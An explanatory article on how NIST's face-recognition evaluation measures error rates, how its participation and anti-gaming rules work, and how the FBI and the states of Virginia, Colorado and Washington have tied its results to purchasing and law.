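# What Government Face-Recognition Testing Teaches About Tying AI Evaluations to Purchasing and Licensing

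## What does the US government's face-recognition test measure, and how is it run?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), an ongoing test of face-recognition software. NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department and has no power to forbid a product. It has tested vendors' algorithms since 2000, and until 2023 it called the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). Developers anywhere can submit software for free. NIST runs the software on photographs the developers never see and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

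Federal agencies and US states have made results from the face-recognition test a condition of purchase, a more consequential use than the research comparison it began as. Governments now evaluate advanced AI models too, and have begun to connect those evaluations to purchasing and release. The face-recognition test is much older, so vendors, buyers and legislators have had years to react to its scores. Their reactions are hard to understand without knowing what the scores measure.

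### From two photographs to a score

Face-recognition software does two jobs. In verification, or 1:1, it decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveler's face with their passport photo. In identification, or 1:N, it searches a database of many people, the gallery, for the person in one photograph, the probe.

Both jobs use the same operation, which NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) breaks into steps in *Face Recognition*. The software finds the face in each photograph and aligns it. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a string of numbers that represents it. The software compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match. Developers protect the methods that produce the score as their intellectual property. The system's owner chooses the threshold, which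 is a policy decision.

The score has no natural unit. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns against reading a score as the probability of a match. Interpreting a score requires measuring how often comparisons between different people reach it. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gives the pair a score of 0.4118, which is a strong match despite looking low, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score so high. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gives the same pair 2521, a score that almost half of all comparisons between different people would reach.

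NIST measures two error rates for verification. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly calls a match. To calculate it, NIST runs the software on pairs of photographs of different people, counts the scores at or above the threshold, and divides by the number of pairs. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that the software fails to match. NIST calculates it the same way, but uses pairs that show the same person and counts the scores below the threshold.

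A small invented example shows how the two rates pull against each other. Suppose ten pairs of photographs that each show one person get these scores:

0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.43

Ten pairs that show two different people get these:

0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.20, 0.16, 0.11, 0.04

The software is mostly right, since the first row is mostly higher than the second. But the rows overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

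| Threshold | Same person, no match (FNMR) | Different people, match (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.40 this software never misses a match, and at 0.70 it never makes a false one, so a vendor could truthfully claim either. An accuracy figure therefore means little without its operating point, the threshold and conditions used to measure it. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer has to build software whose two rows of scores overlap less.

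Which error matters more depends on the use, as NIST's examples show. At the door of a building, a miss makes an employee try again. When a visa applicant reapplies under a new name after a refusal, a miss helps the applicant and harms the country. At a boarding gate, a false match could let a stowaway onto the plane. System owners usually set the threshold to meet a target for false positives, either for security or to limit how many candidates human reviewers have to check.

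### Why searching is harder than comparing

Identification has its own two error rates. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for a person in the gallery that fail to return that person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for a person not in the gallery in which any candidate reaches the threshold. NIST measures FNIR with probes of people who have a photograph in the gallery, and FPIR with a separate set of probes of people who don't.

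That word "any" makes searching much the harder job. When the person is absent, the software has to give a low score to every single entry in the gallery. If each comparison were an independent draw, the relation would be

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where N is the number of people in the gallery. Take a false match rate of one in a million, which sounds superb, and a gallery of 1.6 million people. The formula gives an FPIR of about 80 percent: four out of five searches for an absent person would bring up a stranger. To get the figure down to one search in a thousand, the false match rate would have to fall to roughly one in 1.6 billion. Real comparisons are not independent, and the make-up of the gallery matters as well as its size, so this is only a rough guide. NIST measures FPIR directly. But the arithmetic does explain why nobody can carry an error rate over from verification to search,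 or from a small gallery to a large one.

NIST also tests searches that use no threshold, which it calls investigation. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, and a person looks through them. Police use the technology this way after a crime. The software misses if the right person does not come first on the list, though NIST also measures longer lists. This mode has no useful false positive rate because the list is always full. In one of NIST's tests, it holds 50 candidates whether or not the person is in the gallery. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that when the person is absent, the reviewer has to reject every candidate. A low miss rate in investigation mode therefore means that the right face usually comes first if it is in the gallery. It does not measure how often a police department's reviewers will pick a wrong face when the right one is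 absent, because that depends on the reviewers.

### Reading an entry on the leaderboard

NIST publishes the results on its website in tables it calls leaderboards. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarizes the verification table as it stood on October 19, 2026. It lists the company's own algorithm, neurotechnology-021, with an FNMR of 0.19 percent at an FMR of 0.0001 percent for comparing visa photographs with border photographs.

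The test compares photographs of US visa applicants, which are mostly of high quality, with webcam pictures of people at border crossings. The threshold is set so that one in a million comparisons between two different people of the same sex produces a match. At that threshold, the software fails to recognize the traveler in 19 of every 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person. The best developer's algorithm fails in 14, and the median developer's in 78. Verification doesn't use a gallery, so there is no gallery size to report.

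NIST fixes the false match rate and compares algorithms on their false non-match rate. Otherwise the results wouldn't be comparable, because each developer could choose its own trade-off between the two errors. The fixed rate differs between types of photograph, and the results differ much more.

| Photographs compared | FMR fixed at | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
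| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, heads at angles 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border with unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Neurotechnology took these figures from NIST's table, which lists 451 developers. The developers' results on mugshots are close together. On border photographs, the median developer misses about 17 times as many people as the best one, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the fact alone that a company has "taken part in NIST testing." On kiosk photographs, which a machine takes without anyone asking the traveler to look up, even the best developer misses one person in thirty, at a more lenient false match rate than in the border test.

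An entry in the identification track also includes the gallery size. NIST produces a report card for each algorithm. The one for recognito_002, which Recognito submitted in November 2023, gives this result for frontal mugshots, in summary: rank 3 of 449, N = 1,600,000, FNIR = 0.0013, FPIR = 0.001. The gallery held 1.6 million people, and NIST set the threshold so that one in a thousand searches for someone not in the gallery returned a match. At that threshold, the algorithm failed to return the right person in 13 of every 10,000 searches for someone in the gallery, compared with 11 for the first-place algorithm. Newer entries will have changed the ranks since.

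On mugshots in profile, at the same gallery size and FPIR, recognito_002 missed 1,451 people in 10,000, over a hundred times as many as in the first line of the card, but still ranked 11th of 379. An algorithm can rank high despite a high error rate if the task is hard for all of them. Algorithms with nearly equal error rates can also have different ranks. On frontal mugshots, first and third place differ by two people in 10,000.

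The default tab of the 1:N leaderboard shows only each developer's most accurate algorithm. NIST says this is so that readers can compare suppliers quickly. It is a fair way to compare what companies are capable of, but a company's other algorithms, perhaps including the one in the product it sells, are under another tab.

### From signed agreement to published score

To take part, an organization first mails NIST a signed paper original of the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, with the signers' business cards attached. One signer must have the authority to commit the organization to the terms and one must know the software in detail, though the same person can fill both roles. NIST refuses applications from generic e-mail addresses and, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions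 (FAQs)* (2019), expects the organization to have more than a trivial web presence. This version of the agreement, for the 1:N track, dates from January 13, 2021. NIST has since renamed the program, but its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025) states that the procedures for participation and submission "remain unchanged".

Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reported on October 15 that new participants in the identification (1:N) track must first reach a minimum level of performance in verification (1:1). NIST (2019) already wanted developers to show "high accuracy" in the 1:1 track before they entered the 1:N track, and the new rule makes that a minimum standard. NIST may want one because software that confuses strangers too often in single comparisons will return a false candidate in nearly every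 search of several million people, and finding that out would take a lot of computing time. The minimum only controls who may take the test and doesn't certify any product as fit for use.

The developer then sends NIST the software as a compiled library, a file that a computer can run but from which a person cannot easily read the method. NIST tests it as a black box, so a company can have its main asset measured without revealing how it works. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* notes that the library has to fit a C++ programming interface so that NIST's own program can give it photographs and collect templates and scores. Developers encrypt and sign the file before sending it, and NIST promises to protect it as proprietary information, use it only for the test and pass it to no third party without permission.

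Grother and colleagues set out what happens next, and each stage has to finish before the next begins.

NIST first validates the software. The developer has already run it on a small set of images supplied by NIST, and NIST runs it on the same images to check that the outputs are identical. This check is meant to ensure that the software behaves at NIST as it did for the developer, and it also answers in advance any complaint that NIST ran it wrongly. If the outputs differ, the developer may send a corrected version or ask NIST to continue anyway. The validation images don't count toward the score, and NIST warns that they may not resemble the real test images.

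NIST next checks the software's speed. If it runs too slowly, NIST stops work on it and asks for a faster version. NIST posts no results in that case, but it reserves the right to post that the software arrived and could not complete the test. NIST also returns software that crashes to the developer, with whatever diagnostic information it has.

The full evaluation uses sequestered data, photographs that NIST withholds from developers so that they cannot train on them. The mugshot and border sets each cover more than a million people, according to Neurotechnology, and the largest mugshot gallery in the 1:N track holds 12 million. Size matters because measuring an error that happens once in a million comparisons requires many millions of comparisons.

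Developers have asked NIST for training images, and NIST has declined. It says that customers nearly always use such software as delivered, without adapting it to their own photographs, and that the test should reflect this. For the same reason, the software is not allowed to learn from the images it processes during the test. FRTE only partly imitates real use, because it is a technology test, which runs an algorithm on stored images. A scenario test would try a whole system, including the camera, on people in a staged setting, and an operational test would measure a system in real use.

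The test has no closing date or annual round. Grother and colleagues describe a report that NIST regenerates whenever a new algorithm completes the test, so older entries always appear alongside the newest ones. The report covers error rates, speed, memory use and template size.

### What the rules guard against

The best-known rule limits each developer to submitting one algorithm per track every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues say the rule is meant to limit how fast developers can tune to the test data and how much computing NIST has to pay for.

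The first reason applies even though developers never see the data, because each score they receive reveals a little about the hidden photographs. A developer who could submit every day might send a hundred slightly different versions, keep whichever did best, and start again from there. After enough rounds, the software would suit NIST's photographs better than faces in general, and its score would overstate its accuracy elsewhere. At three submissions a year, this is slow but still possible. A developer who has used every opportunity since NIST stated the rule in November 2019 has had about twenty rounds of feedback, much of it on the same kinds of photograph. NIST reserves the right to change the limit at any time.

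The software may not contact a server, open a file or use anything except the computer's main memory, unless NIST's interface allows it. The rule prevents some obvious ways to cheat. With a network connection, the software could send the test photographs to its developer for later training, or pass the hard ones to a bigger system or a person and return their answer as its own. Grother and colleagues set the harshest penalty in the rules for breaking this one. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests for the organization, deletes all the organization's test reports and may make the violation public.

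Two further rules stop a company from taking the test in private and revealing the result only if it is good, which would skew the published table without readers knowing. NIST accepts no anonymous entries and publishes all results it obtains with the organization's name, and a developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives the software. A company can still test its software on its own photographs first and submit it only when it expects to do well. Software that proves too slow may also go unreported, since NIST is allowed to mention such failures but not required to.

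Participants also agree in advance not to file any claim related to the test against its staff, its sponsors or any US government agency. This waiver has no practical effect on a university with a prototype, but it might matter to a company that loses a contract because of its score.

### What the rules allow

Under NIST's agreement, a submission "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". It only has to be stable and fit the interface. This rule is sensible, even necessary, in a research test because universities may enter, and they have no products. NIST also learns sooner what the technology can do if developers send their newest work. The agreement for one of NIST's fingerprint tests has the same clause.

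Each score applies to one file that a developer sent to NIST on a particular date. The product on offer may contain that file, an older one, or a lighter one that runs on cheaper machines, and the test doesn't show which. Because NIST promises developers confidentiality, a buyer can't get the file from NIST to compare unless the developer consents. Even a buyer who gets the tested algorithm has to choose a threshold, and NIST notes that threshold values often change from one version to the next. After an upgrade, the old setting may produce a different error rate from the one the buyer chose.

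Developers may use their results for their own purposes, including advertising. NIST requires them to add the address of the test's website and a notice that the results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company". Many advertise their results. For example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first on the gallery of 12 million mugshots, but did not give the error rate. NIST's own reports carry a stronger disclaimer than the one it requires from developers. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), a product's appearance in the report does not imply that it is the best available for the purpose.

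Under the agreement, NIST also has no obligation to give participants special consideration for future contracts. The agreement does not limit how other agencies may use published scores when deciding what to buy.

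## How did a research test become a condition of federal purchasing?

Federal agencies expected buyers to use the results of the first vendor test, in 2000, but only as one source of information among many. By 2026 the FBI was telling companies they would need published NIST results to supply it with matching software.

### Testing prototypes, then products

In 1993 a counterdrug office of the US Defense Department began the Face Recognition Technology program (FERET). The office wanted software to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff, but the technology existed mainly as prototypes in universities and research laboratories. It therefore paid for research, collected photographs for the researchers, and sponsored tests of their algorithms in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the tests were meant to measure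 progress and identify directions for future research. The office gave researchers only part of its collection of 14,126 photographs and withheld the rest for later tests, a precaution NIST still takes.

By 2000, companies were selling face-recognition systems, and agencies wanted to know which ones to buy. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001) explain in *Evaluation Report* that "repeated inquiries from numerous government agencies" led the counterdrug office to set up FRVT 2000. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, co-sponsored it. The sponsors had found no existing test that was both public and large enough to trust completely. They had also seen vendors and customers quote impressive accuracy figures without details of the tests behind them, which made the figures "virtually useless". So they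 wanted to find out how good the products were and to teach the industry and the public how to report results.

NIST designed FRVT 2000 and two Navy centers ran it, according to the archived program page *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*. It was closer to a product test than today's FRTE is. Only companies with a system commercially available in the United States could enter, and they had to itemize its cost because the sponsors intended to publish the street price with the results. The sponsors e-mailed 24 companies, of which eight signed up and five took part. One company that withdrew said the test was "too unconstrained for our currently released product".

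Each vendor's software compared 13,872 stored photographs with one another. Each vendor also set up a complete system, choosing its own camera and lighting, for a small live test of access control. The sponsors kept the live test short because they weren't paying the vendors and thought it unfair to ask them to fund several weeks of work.

Blackburn and colleagues write that they did not design the evaluation "to be a buyer's guide", and they warn readers not to pick a winner from a single chart. But they also write that agencies will use the results "as a major factor when determining future procurement and/or development efforts". The two statements are compatible if buyers follow the three intended steps: use the results to choose a few systems, try those in a staged version of the job, and test the best one on site before paying for a complete system. The published results cover most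 of the first step, and the buyer has to pay for the other two.

### Who paid for the later tests

In the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress instructed NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, which identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features. NIST and its partners responded with the next round of testing, FRVT 2002. According to NIST, the agency itself, DARPA, the National Institute of Justice, the State Department, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the FBI provided resources for the test. Other agencies also supported it, including the US Customs Service, the Canadian Passport Office and Australian Customs.

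These sponsors wanted to know whether face recognition could handle large, real applications. The State Department supplied 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from its archive of Mexican visa applicants. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) used them to measure for the first time how accuracy changes as the database grows. It also measured how accuracy declines as photographs age. The best systems verified 90 percent of people at a false acceptance rate of 1 percent, up from 80 percent two years earlier. A report to Congress included the key results, and in an appendix NIST recommended using both fingerprints and faces at the border, but did not advise on which company's technology to buy.

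The next round, FRVT 2006, had sponsors from Homeland Security, the FBI, the National Institute of Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues). The sponsors wanted to measure progress since 2002 and to get an independent check on whether a separate research program, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, had met its goal of improving performance by a factor of ten.

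Meanwhile, the test had become less focused on commercial products. The 2002 round had no live test and accepted mature prototypes as well as commercial systems. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists 22 organizations, including several universities, from 10 countries that submitted algorithms. Agencies could therefore no longer assume that the tested software was for sale.

Vendors were nevertheless already using the results to sell their products. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *That face! Those eyes! How recognizable?* (2007), L-1 Identity Solutions, whose algorithms had done well in 2006, called the results "third-party validation" of its products.

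NIST held further rounds in 2010 and 2013. As the technology improved faster, companies asked for more frequent tests, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). In 2017 NIST began accepting verification algorithms at any time, and in February 2018 it opened testing of identification algorithms. NIST said it wanted to fit the test to developers' schedules. The change also helped buyers, who no longer had to rely on results that might be four years old.

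Charles Romine, then head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told Congress in his February 2020 testimony, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, that participation had also grown, from 16 organizations in the 2013 round to 40 in the 2018 identification test, which evaluated 127 algorithms. The FBI supplied the mugshots for the 2018 test, 26 million images of 12 million people. In a report on the continuous test, NIST (2021) thanked three parts of Homeland Security for their support, including Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

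In 2023 NIST split the program into FRTE, which tests face recognition, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which tests software that analyzes a photograph without identifying anyone, for example by estimating age.

Many of the agencies that supported the test over these years were also large buyers of face recognition, and some had supplied the photographs. This made the results more relevant to them than to most other buyers. For example, an FBI official can look up how well an algorithm searched the FBI's own mugshots.

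### What agencies have asked for

Buyers can use a test result in several ways. They can set an entry requirement, under which a company must have a published result, however poor. They can set a minimum score and reject any product whose error rate is above a fixed limit. In a competitive bid, they can also award points for accuracy, so a company with a weaker result can make up for it with a lower price.

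The FBI has announced an entry requirement for software that could support or replace the matching algorithms in its Next Generation Identification system, which holds more than a billion fingerprint, face, iris and other records. The bureau has issued three requests for information, and the third used firmer language about NIST than the first two.

In the first request, which Biometric Update covered in *FBI looking at biometric matching algorithms for NGI, issues RFI*, the FBI invited companies to submit their algorithms to NIST and said the results would inform its business decisions. The FBI repeated the invitation in similar words in its second *Request for Information*, posted in November 2025. In the third, posted on May 29, 2026, the FBI wrote that results published by NIST "will be a requirement" for any company that wants to sell it matching algorithms, according to FedScoop's *FBI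 looks to beef up its biometric matching capabilities*.

The FBI has not yet bought anything under this rule. The FBI (2026) listing describes the notice as market research and states that it implies no contract or funding. Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization* reports that another notice, expected before the end of 2026, will set a deadline for submitting working algorithms for testing. The FBI will not consider an algorithm that arrives late or doesn't work with NIST's programming interface.

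As Biometric Update describes it, the condition is to take part in the test and have published results, so a company would meet it whatever its rank. The FBI has also asked vendors for their error rates, response times and prices, which it could weigh later in a competitive bid. It requires foreign companies to have a secure facility in the United States for building the software, and all software has to run in a government-approved cloud and be available 99.95 percent of the time.

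The FBI's face gallery is also about 15 times the size of NIST's largest mugshot gallery, with 175 million records. False positives become more likely as a gallery grows, so the FBI can't take its own false positive rate from NIST's table, but it can use the table to decide which algorithms to try.

NIST's new minimum for the 1:N track, which Singal reported in October 2026, may make the FBI's requirement stricter than it looks. A new vendor whose software scores too low in verification can't enter the identification test, so it would have no published identification results and presumably couldn't offer the FBI software for searching faces. If so, NIST's entry rule would also set a minimum score for new FBI suppliers, although neither agency has described it that way.

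In 2023 the US Air Force sought face recognition for a vehicle gate at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois. Biometric Update's *USAF considers adding face biometrics to plate reading at base* reports that applicants' algorithms should rank in NIST's global top five. Only US-based companies were eligible, so very few may have qualified. A rank requirement is also unstable, because a newer entry can push a company from fifth place to sixth without any change in the company's software.

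In 2018 the State Department planned to award IDEMIA a new contract without competition, and it used a NIST ranking to help justify this. IDEMIA already screened more than 30 million passport and visa applicants a year for the department. Biometric Update's *US Dept of State intends to award IDEMIA with facial recognition contract* quotes the department's justification, which cites NIST's test as showing that IDEMIA had "the most accurate non-Russian or Chinese software". The department also argued that a new supplier would have to recreate about 360 million face templates, because each company stores them in its own format. That argument would have favored IDEMIA even if a competitor had scored slightly better, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed to the decision.

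Homeland Security has not always set an accuracy threshold when buying face recognition. Its request for a supplier for airport document checks, in a contract worth up to $128 million, specified many performance requirements but no such threshold, according to Biometric Update's *CAT2 request goes out for facial recognition at US airports*.

CBP, which is part of Homeland Security, gets more direct help. It relies on both NIST and a Homeland Security test center to evaluate the algorithms it uses, as FedScoop reports in *Biometrics are pushed to improve as DHS, NIST continue to test algorithms*. Romine told Congress that NIST was also working with CBP to recommend algorithms, thresholds and ways of assembling galleries for the system it uses to check travelers' faces. This advice covers the settings a buyer has to choose after reading the leaderboard.

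There is less evidence about foreign governments. Canadian, British and Australian bodies supported FRVT 2002, which shows early interest. More recently, in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, an executive of Tech5, which sells fingerprint and face recognition, said that customers use NIST's fingerprint tests "as a reference" when they choose large systems for national identity, elections and passports. The remark comes from a company whose algorithm had just done well, and using a test as a reference is much looser than the FBI's requirement.

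### Why buyers relied on NIST

Buyers had good reason to want an independent test because products differed so much in quality. Mei Lee Ngan, a NIST computer scientist, said at an industry event that some algorithms were very capable but that a "long tail" of developers did not do a good job. An agency that chose on price alone could easily end up with a poor algorithm.

Few agencies could have run a comparable test themselves. In FRVT 2002 the software had to make about 15 billion comparisons, using photographs that only a government was likely to have. NIST ran the test once and published the results for everyone. It had no product to sell and tested all the algorithms in the same way, so buyers could compare companies directly, which they could not do with figures from the companies' own tests. NIST also charged vendors nothing, so small companies could afford to take part, and agencies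 could ask for NIST results that any serious vendor could obtain.

There were also few alternatives. Brian Martin, a research director at IDEMIA, told Route Fifty in 2018 that NIST's was "the only independent testing of these commercial technologies". Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?* makes the slightly weaker claim that no other program in the world is exactly like it. Homeland Security also runs tests, in which paid volunteers walk past complete systems and the department measures how quickly and reliably those systems capture and match people. Only NIST's program lets a buyer compare hundreds of algorithms.

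Reliance on the test probably also reinforced itself. Once some buyers ask for NIST results, a company without them looks as if it is hiding something, so more companies take part. The table of results then becomes more complete and more useful to the next buyer.

The FBI decided to make published results compulsory, and some states went further and put the test into law. NIST, which has no regulatory power, imposed none of these conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) describes NIST's role as research, testing, advice to federal agencies and help with developing standards. Romine told Congress that NIST's biometric evaluations had helped "to guide biometric technology procurements and deployments", so the agency knew about this use and was content with it, but guidance still left the decision to the buyer.

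A practical drawback of this division of roles is that when NIST changes its rules or schedule for scientific or budgetary reasons, it also affects who can sell to the FBI. NIST has paused biometric tests before, according to a headline about their resumption on Biometric Update's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* page. A pause is a nuisance when only researchers and developers are waiting for results, but one just before an FBI deadline could keep a company from making a sale.

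### Online age checks

Governments have begun to require websites and app stores to check users' ages, which software can do by estimating age from a photograph of the face. NIST tests this software in FATE. No regulator has been shown to make a NIST result a condition of approval, as the FBI does for its suppliers. The clearest documented use of the results so far is political. Biometric Update reports that opponents of age checks in app stores used outdated NIST data to make their case during a dispute over a Texas law.

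The FBI will use the software it buys, so it can run further tests before it pays. A regulator of age checks, by contrast, makes rules for companies' purchases and would have to decide in advance which result is good enough for all of them.

That would be difficult because the rankings change with the demographic group, the image resolution, the age threshold and the weight given to different ages, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*. The algorithm with the smallest average error across all ages may not be the best at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If a regulator asked only for a high NIST ranking, each company could pick the ranking in which it did best.

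## What happened when states wrote the test into law?

Virginia, Colorado and Washington have each passed a law on government use of face recognition, and the laws treat NIST's test differently. In Virginia, police could use only software that had reached a minimum score in the test. Colorado excuses vendors from other testing if they take part in NIST's test. Washington requires vendors to open their systems to independent testers, with no exception for companies that NIST has tested. Virginia's law expired on July 1, 2026, and few of the state's police departments are known to have used face recognition while the law was in force.

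### Virginia sets a minimum score

Virginia started with a near-ban. From July 2021, local and campus police could not buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it (Virginia Public Access Project, *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies*, 2021). The ban did not apply to the State Police (Insurance Journal, *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2022).

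Supporters of a new law used that gap to argue for it. Delegate Jay Leftwich, one of the sponsors, told colleagues that the State Police were already using the technology and asked, "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" The Security Industry Association, a trade group that supported the change, reports the remark in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Legislators were also worried about recent murders in Northern Virginia and thought face recognition might have given detectives a lead.

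The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) replaced the ban in April 2022 and covered local, campus and State Police. It authorized 14 uses, such as helping to identify a suspect, a crime victim or a missing person. Police could not track an identified person through public places in real time or cite a match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant.

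The act also required the state's Division of Purchases and Supply to decide which products police could use. The division could approve a product only if NIST had evaluated it in the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm had to show "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more NIST datasets relevant to the application, and "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender". Approved vendors had to submit NIST results every year to confirm they still complied. According to the Security Industry Association, no other state had required a NIST evaluation for police face recognition.

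Legislators did much more work on the rules for police than on the rules for software. A February 9, 2022, committee draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 741* (2022) already has the testing clauses in nearly final form. The legislature later added the list of uses, the ban on live tracking, the limits on the State Police and criminal penalties for operators who break the rules. It never defined "true positives", "relevant" or "minimal".

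### Colorado and Washington ask for access

Colorado and Washington both require, in almost the same words, that a vendor provide a programming interface or other technical means for independent tests of its product. The tests are meant to measure accuracy and to find unfair differences between groups defined by race, skin tone, sex, age or disability. Neither law sets a minimum score, but if a test shows a material difference between groups, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce it.

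Colorado also requires an agency to test a face-recognition system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Such a test covers the agency's own cameras, photographs and staff.

But the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service* removes both duties if the vendor "is a participant" in NIST's ongoing vendor test. The exemption does not depend on the vendor's score, or on whether NIST tested the product the agency is buying. A vendor could qualify with a prototype that finishes last, then supply a different algorithm. NIST's new minimum for the identification track doesn't change this, since a vendor can participate through the verification track instead.

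There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because NIST has millions of photographs and a small agency testing on a few hundred would learn little about rare errors. Colorado might have avoided some duplicated work by excusing vendors only from providing the interface. Excusing the agency from its operational test is harder to defend, because NIST runs algorithms on stored images and does not test the agency's system. The exemption also removes the vendor's duty to fix unfair differences within 90 days, and NIST imposes no such duty on participants.

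In Washington, a vendor must provide access for independent testing even if NIST has tested its software. However, the Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020) does not require anyone to run these tests, or agencies to supply data for them. A tester who finds unfair differences must give the vendor the methods and data in enough detail to reproduce the whole test. This is fair to the vendor, which can check the finding and work on the fault, but the vendor can also train on the photographs, so they are no longer a reliable test of its software. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its photographs secret, but this gives developers less help with their failures.

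### Two ways to reach 98 percent

Virginia's 98 percent looks like the most exact of these rules. An invented example shows how much it leaves open.

Suppose a police department runs 1,000 searches in a year. The person is in the department's gallery in 200 of them and not in the other 800. The department can set its software to either of two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
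| True positives | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | 0.1% | 30% |
| People found, of the 200 in the gallery | 196 | 199 |
| Searches that return a stranger, of the 800 for people not in the gallery | about 1 | 240 |

Both settings meet the 98 percent requirement, the loose one by a wider margin. The loose setting finds three more people than the strict one, but it also returns only strangers in about 239 more searches, and an officer may act on any of those results.

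The statute doesn't limit false positives or set a threshold for measuring true positives, so both the strict and the loose settings are lawful. At the strict threshold, roughly 197 searches return a match, and 196 of them find the right person. At the loose threshold, 439 searches return a match, and 199 of them, or 45 percent, find the right person. A police chief might well take "98 percent true positives" to mean that 98 percent of matches are correct, but that is about right only at the strict threshold.

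The act also allowed a vendor to qualify on a single relevant dataset, and relevance is a matter of judgment. The recognito_002 algorithm, for example, passes easily on frontal mugshots but finds only about 85 percent of people in profile photos. Police could plausibly call both datasets relevant, so the vendor could qualify on the frontal mugshots alone.

"Minimal performance variations" is even vaguer. NIST has found that error rates differ by race, sex and age, but the act does not specify which kind of error must be similar across groups, or how similar. An algorithm could correctly identify people in every group equally often and still mistake one person for another much more often in one group than in another.

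### How the purchasing division filled the gaps

The division had to turn these words into a list of products. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which the division sent to police chiefs, sheriffs and campus police on June 30, explains how it did so.

| Question | 2022 act | 2025 directive |
|---|---|---|
| On how many datasets must an algorithm reach 98 percent? | One or more | Five in verification (1:1), or three in identification (1:N) |
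| Which datasets count? | Those "relevant to the application" | Repeats the act, but counts datasets without a test of relevance |
| At what threshold? | Not specified | None for searches |
| How many false positives are allowed? | Not specified | Not specified |
| How large may demographic differences be? | "Minimal" | Repeats the act, with no number |
| What does an approval cover? | Technology that NIST has evaluated | Named versions, such as idemia-010 |

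The division made the rule considerably stricter by asking for several datasets. NIST's verification table for October 2026 compares six types of photograph. A developer with the median result on each type would reach 98 percent on only three. It would pass under the act but, if the division counted those six types, fail under the directive. Even the best result on kiosk photographs is below 98 percent, so a developer would have to reach 98 percent on all five other types to pass under the directive.

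Yet the verification route does not test what police mostly want to do, which is identify an unknown person. The act defines face recognition as comparing faces "for the purpose of identification", but an algorithm could qualify largely on visa and border photographs, without any result for searching a gallery. NIST fixes the false match rate in verification, but even at a rate that is low for single comparisons, most searches of a large gallery can return strangers.

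The identification route is closer to police work. The heading of the division's list gives its basis as "R=1, T=0", which in NIST's notation means that the right person comes first and the threshold is zero. This is NIST's investigation mode, so 98 percent means that the right person is at the top of the candidate list in 98 of 100 searches for someone in the gallery. The candidate list is always full, even when the person is not in the gallery, so the FPIR, as used in the example above, is 100 percent.

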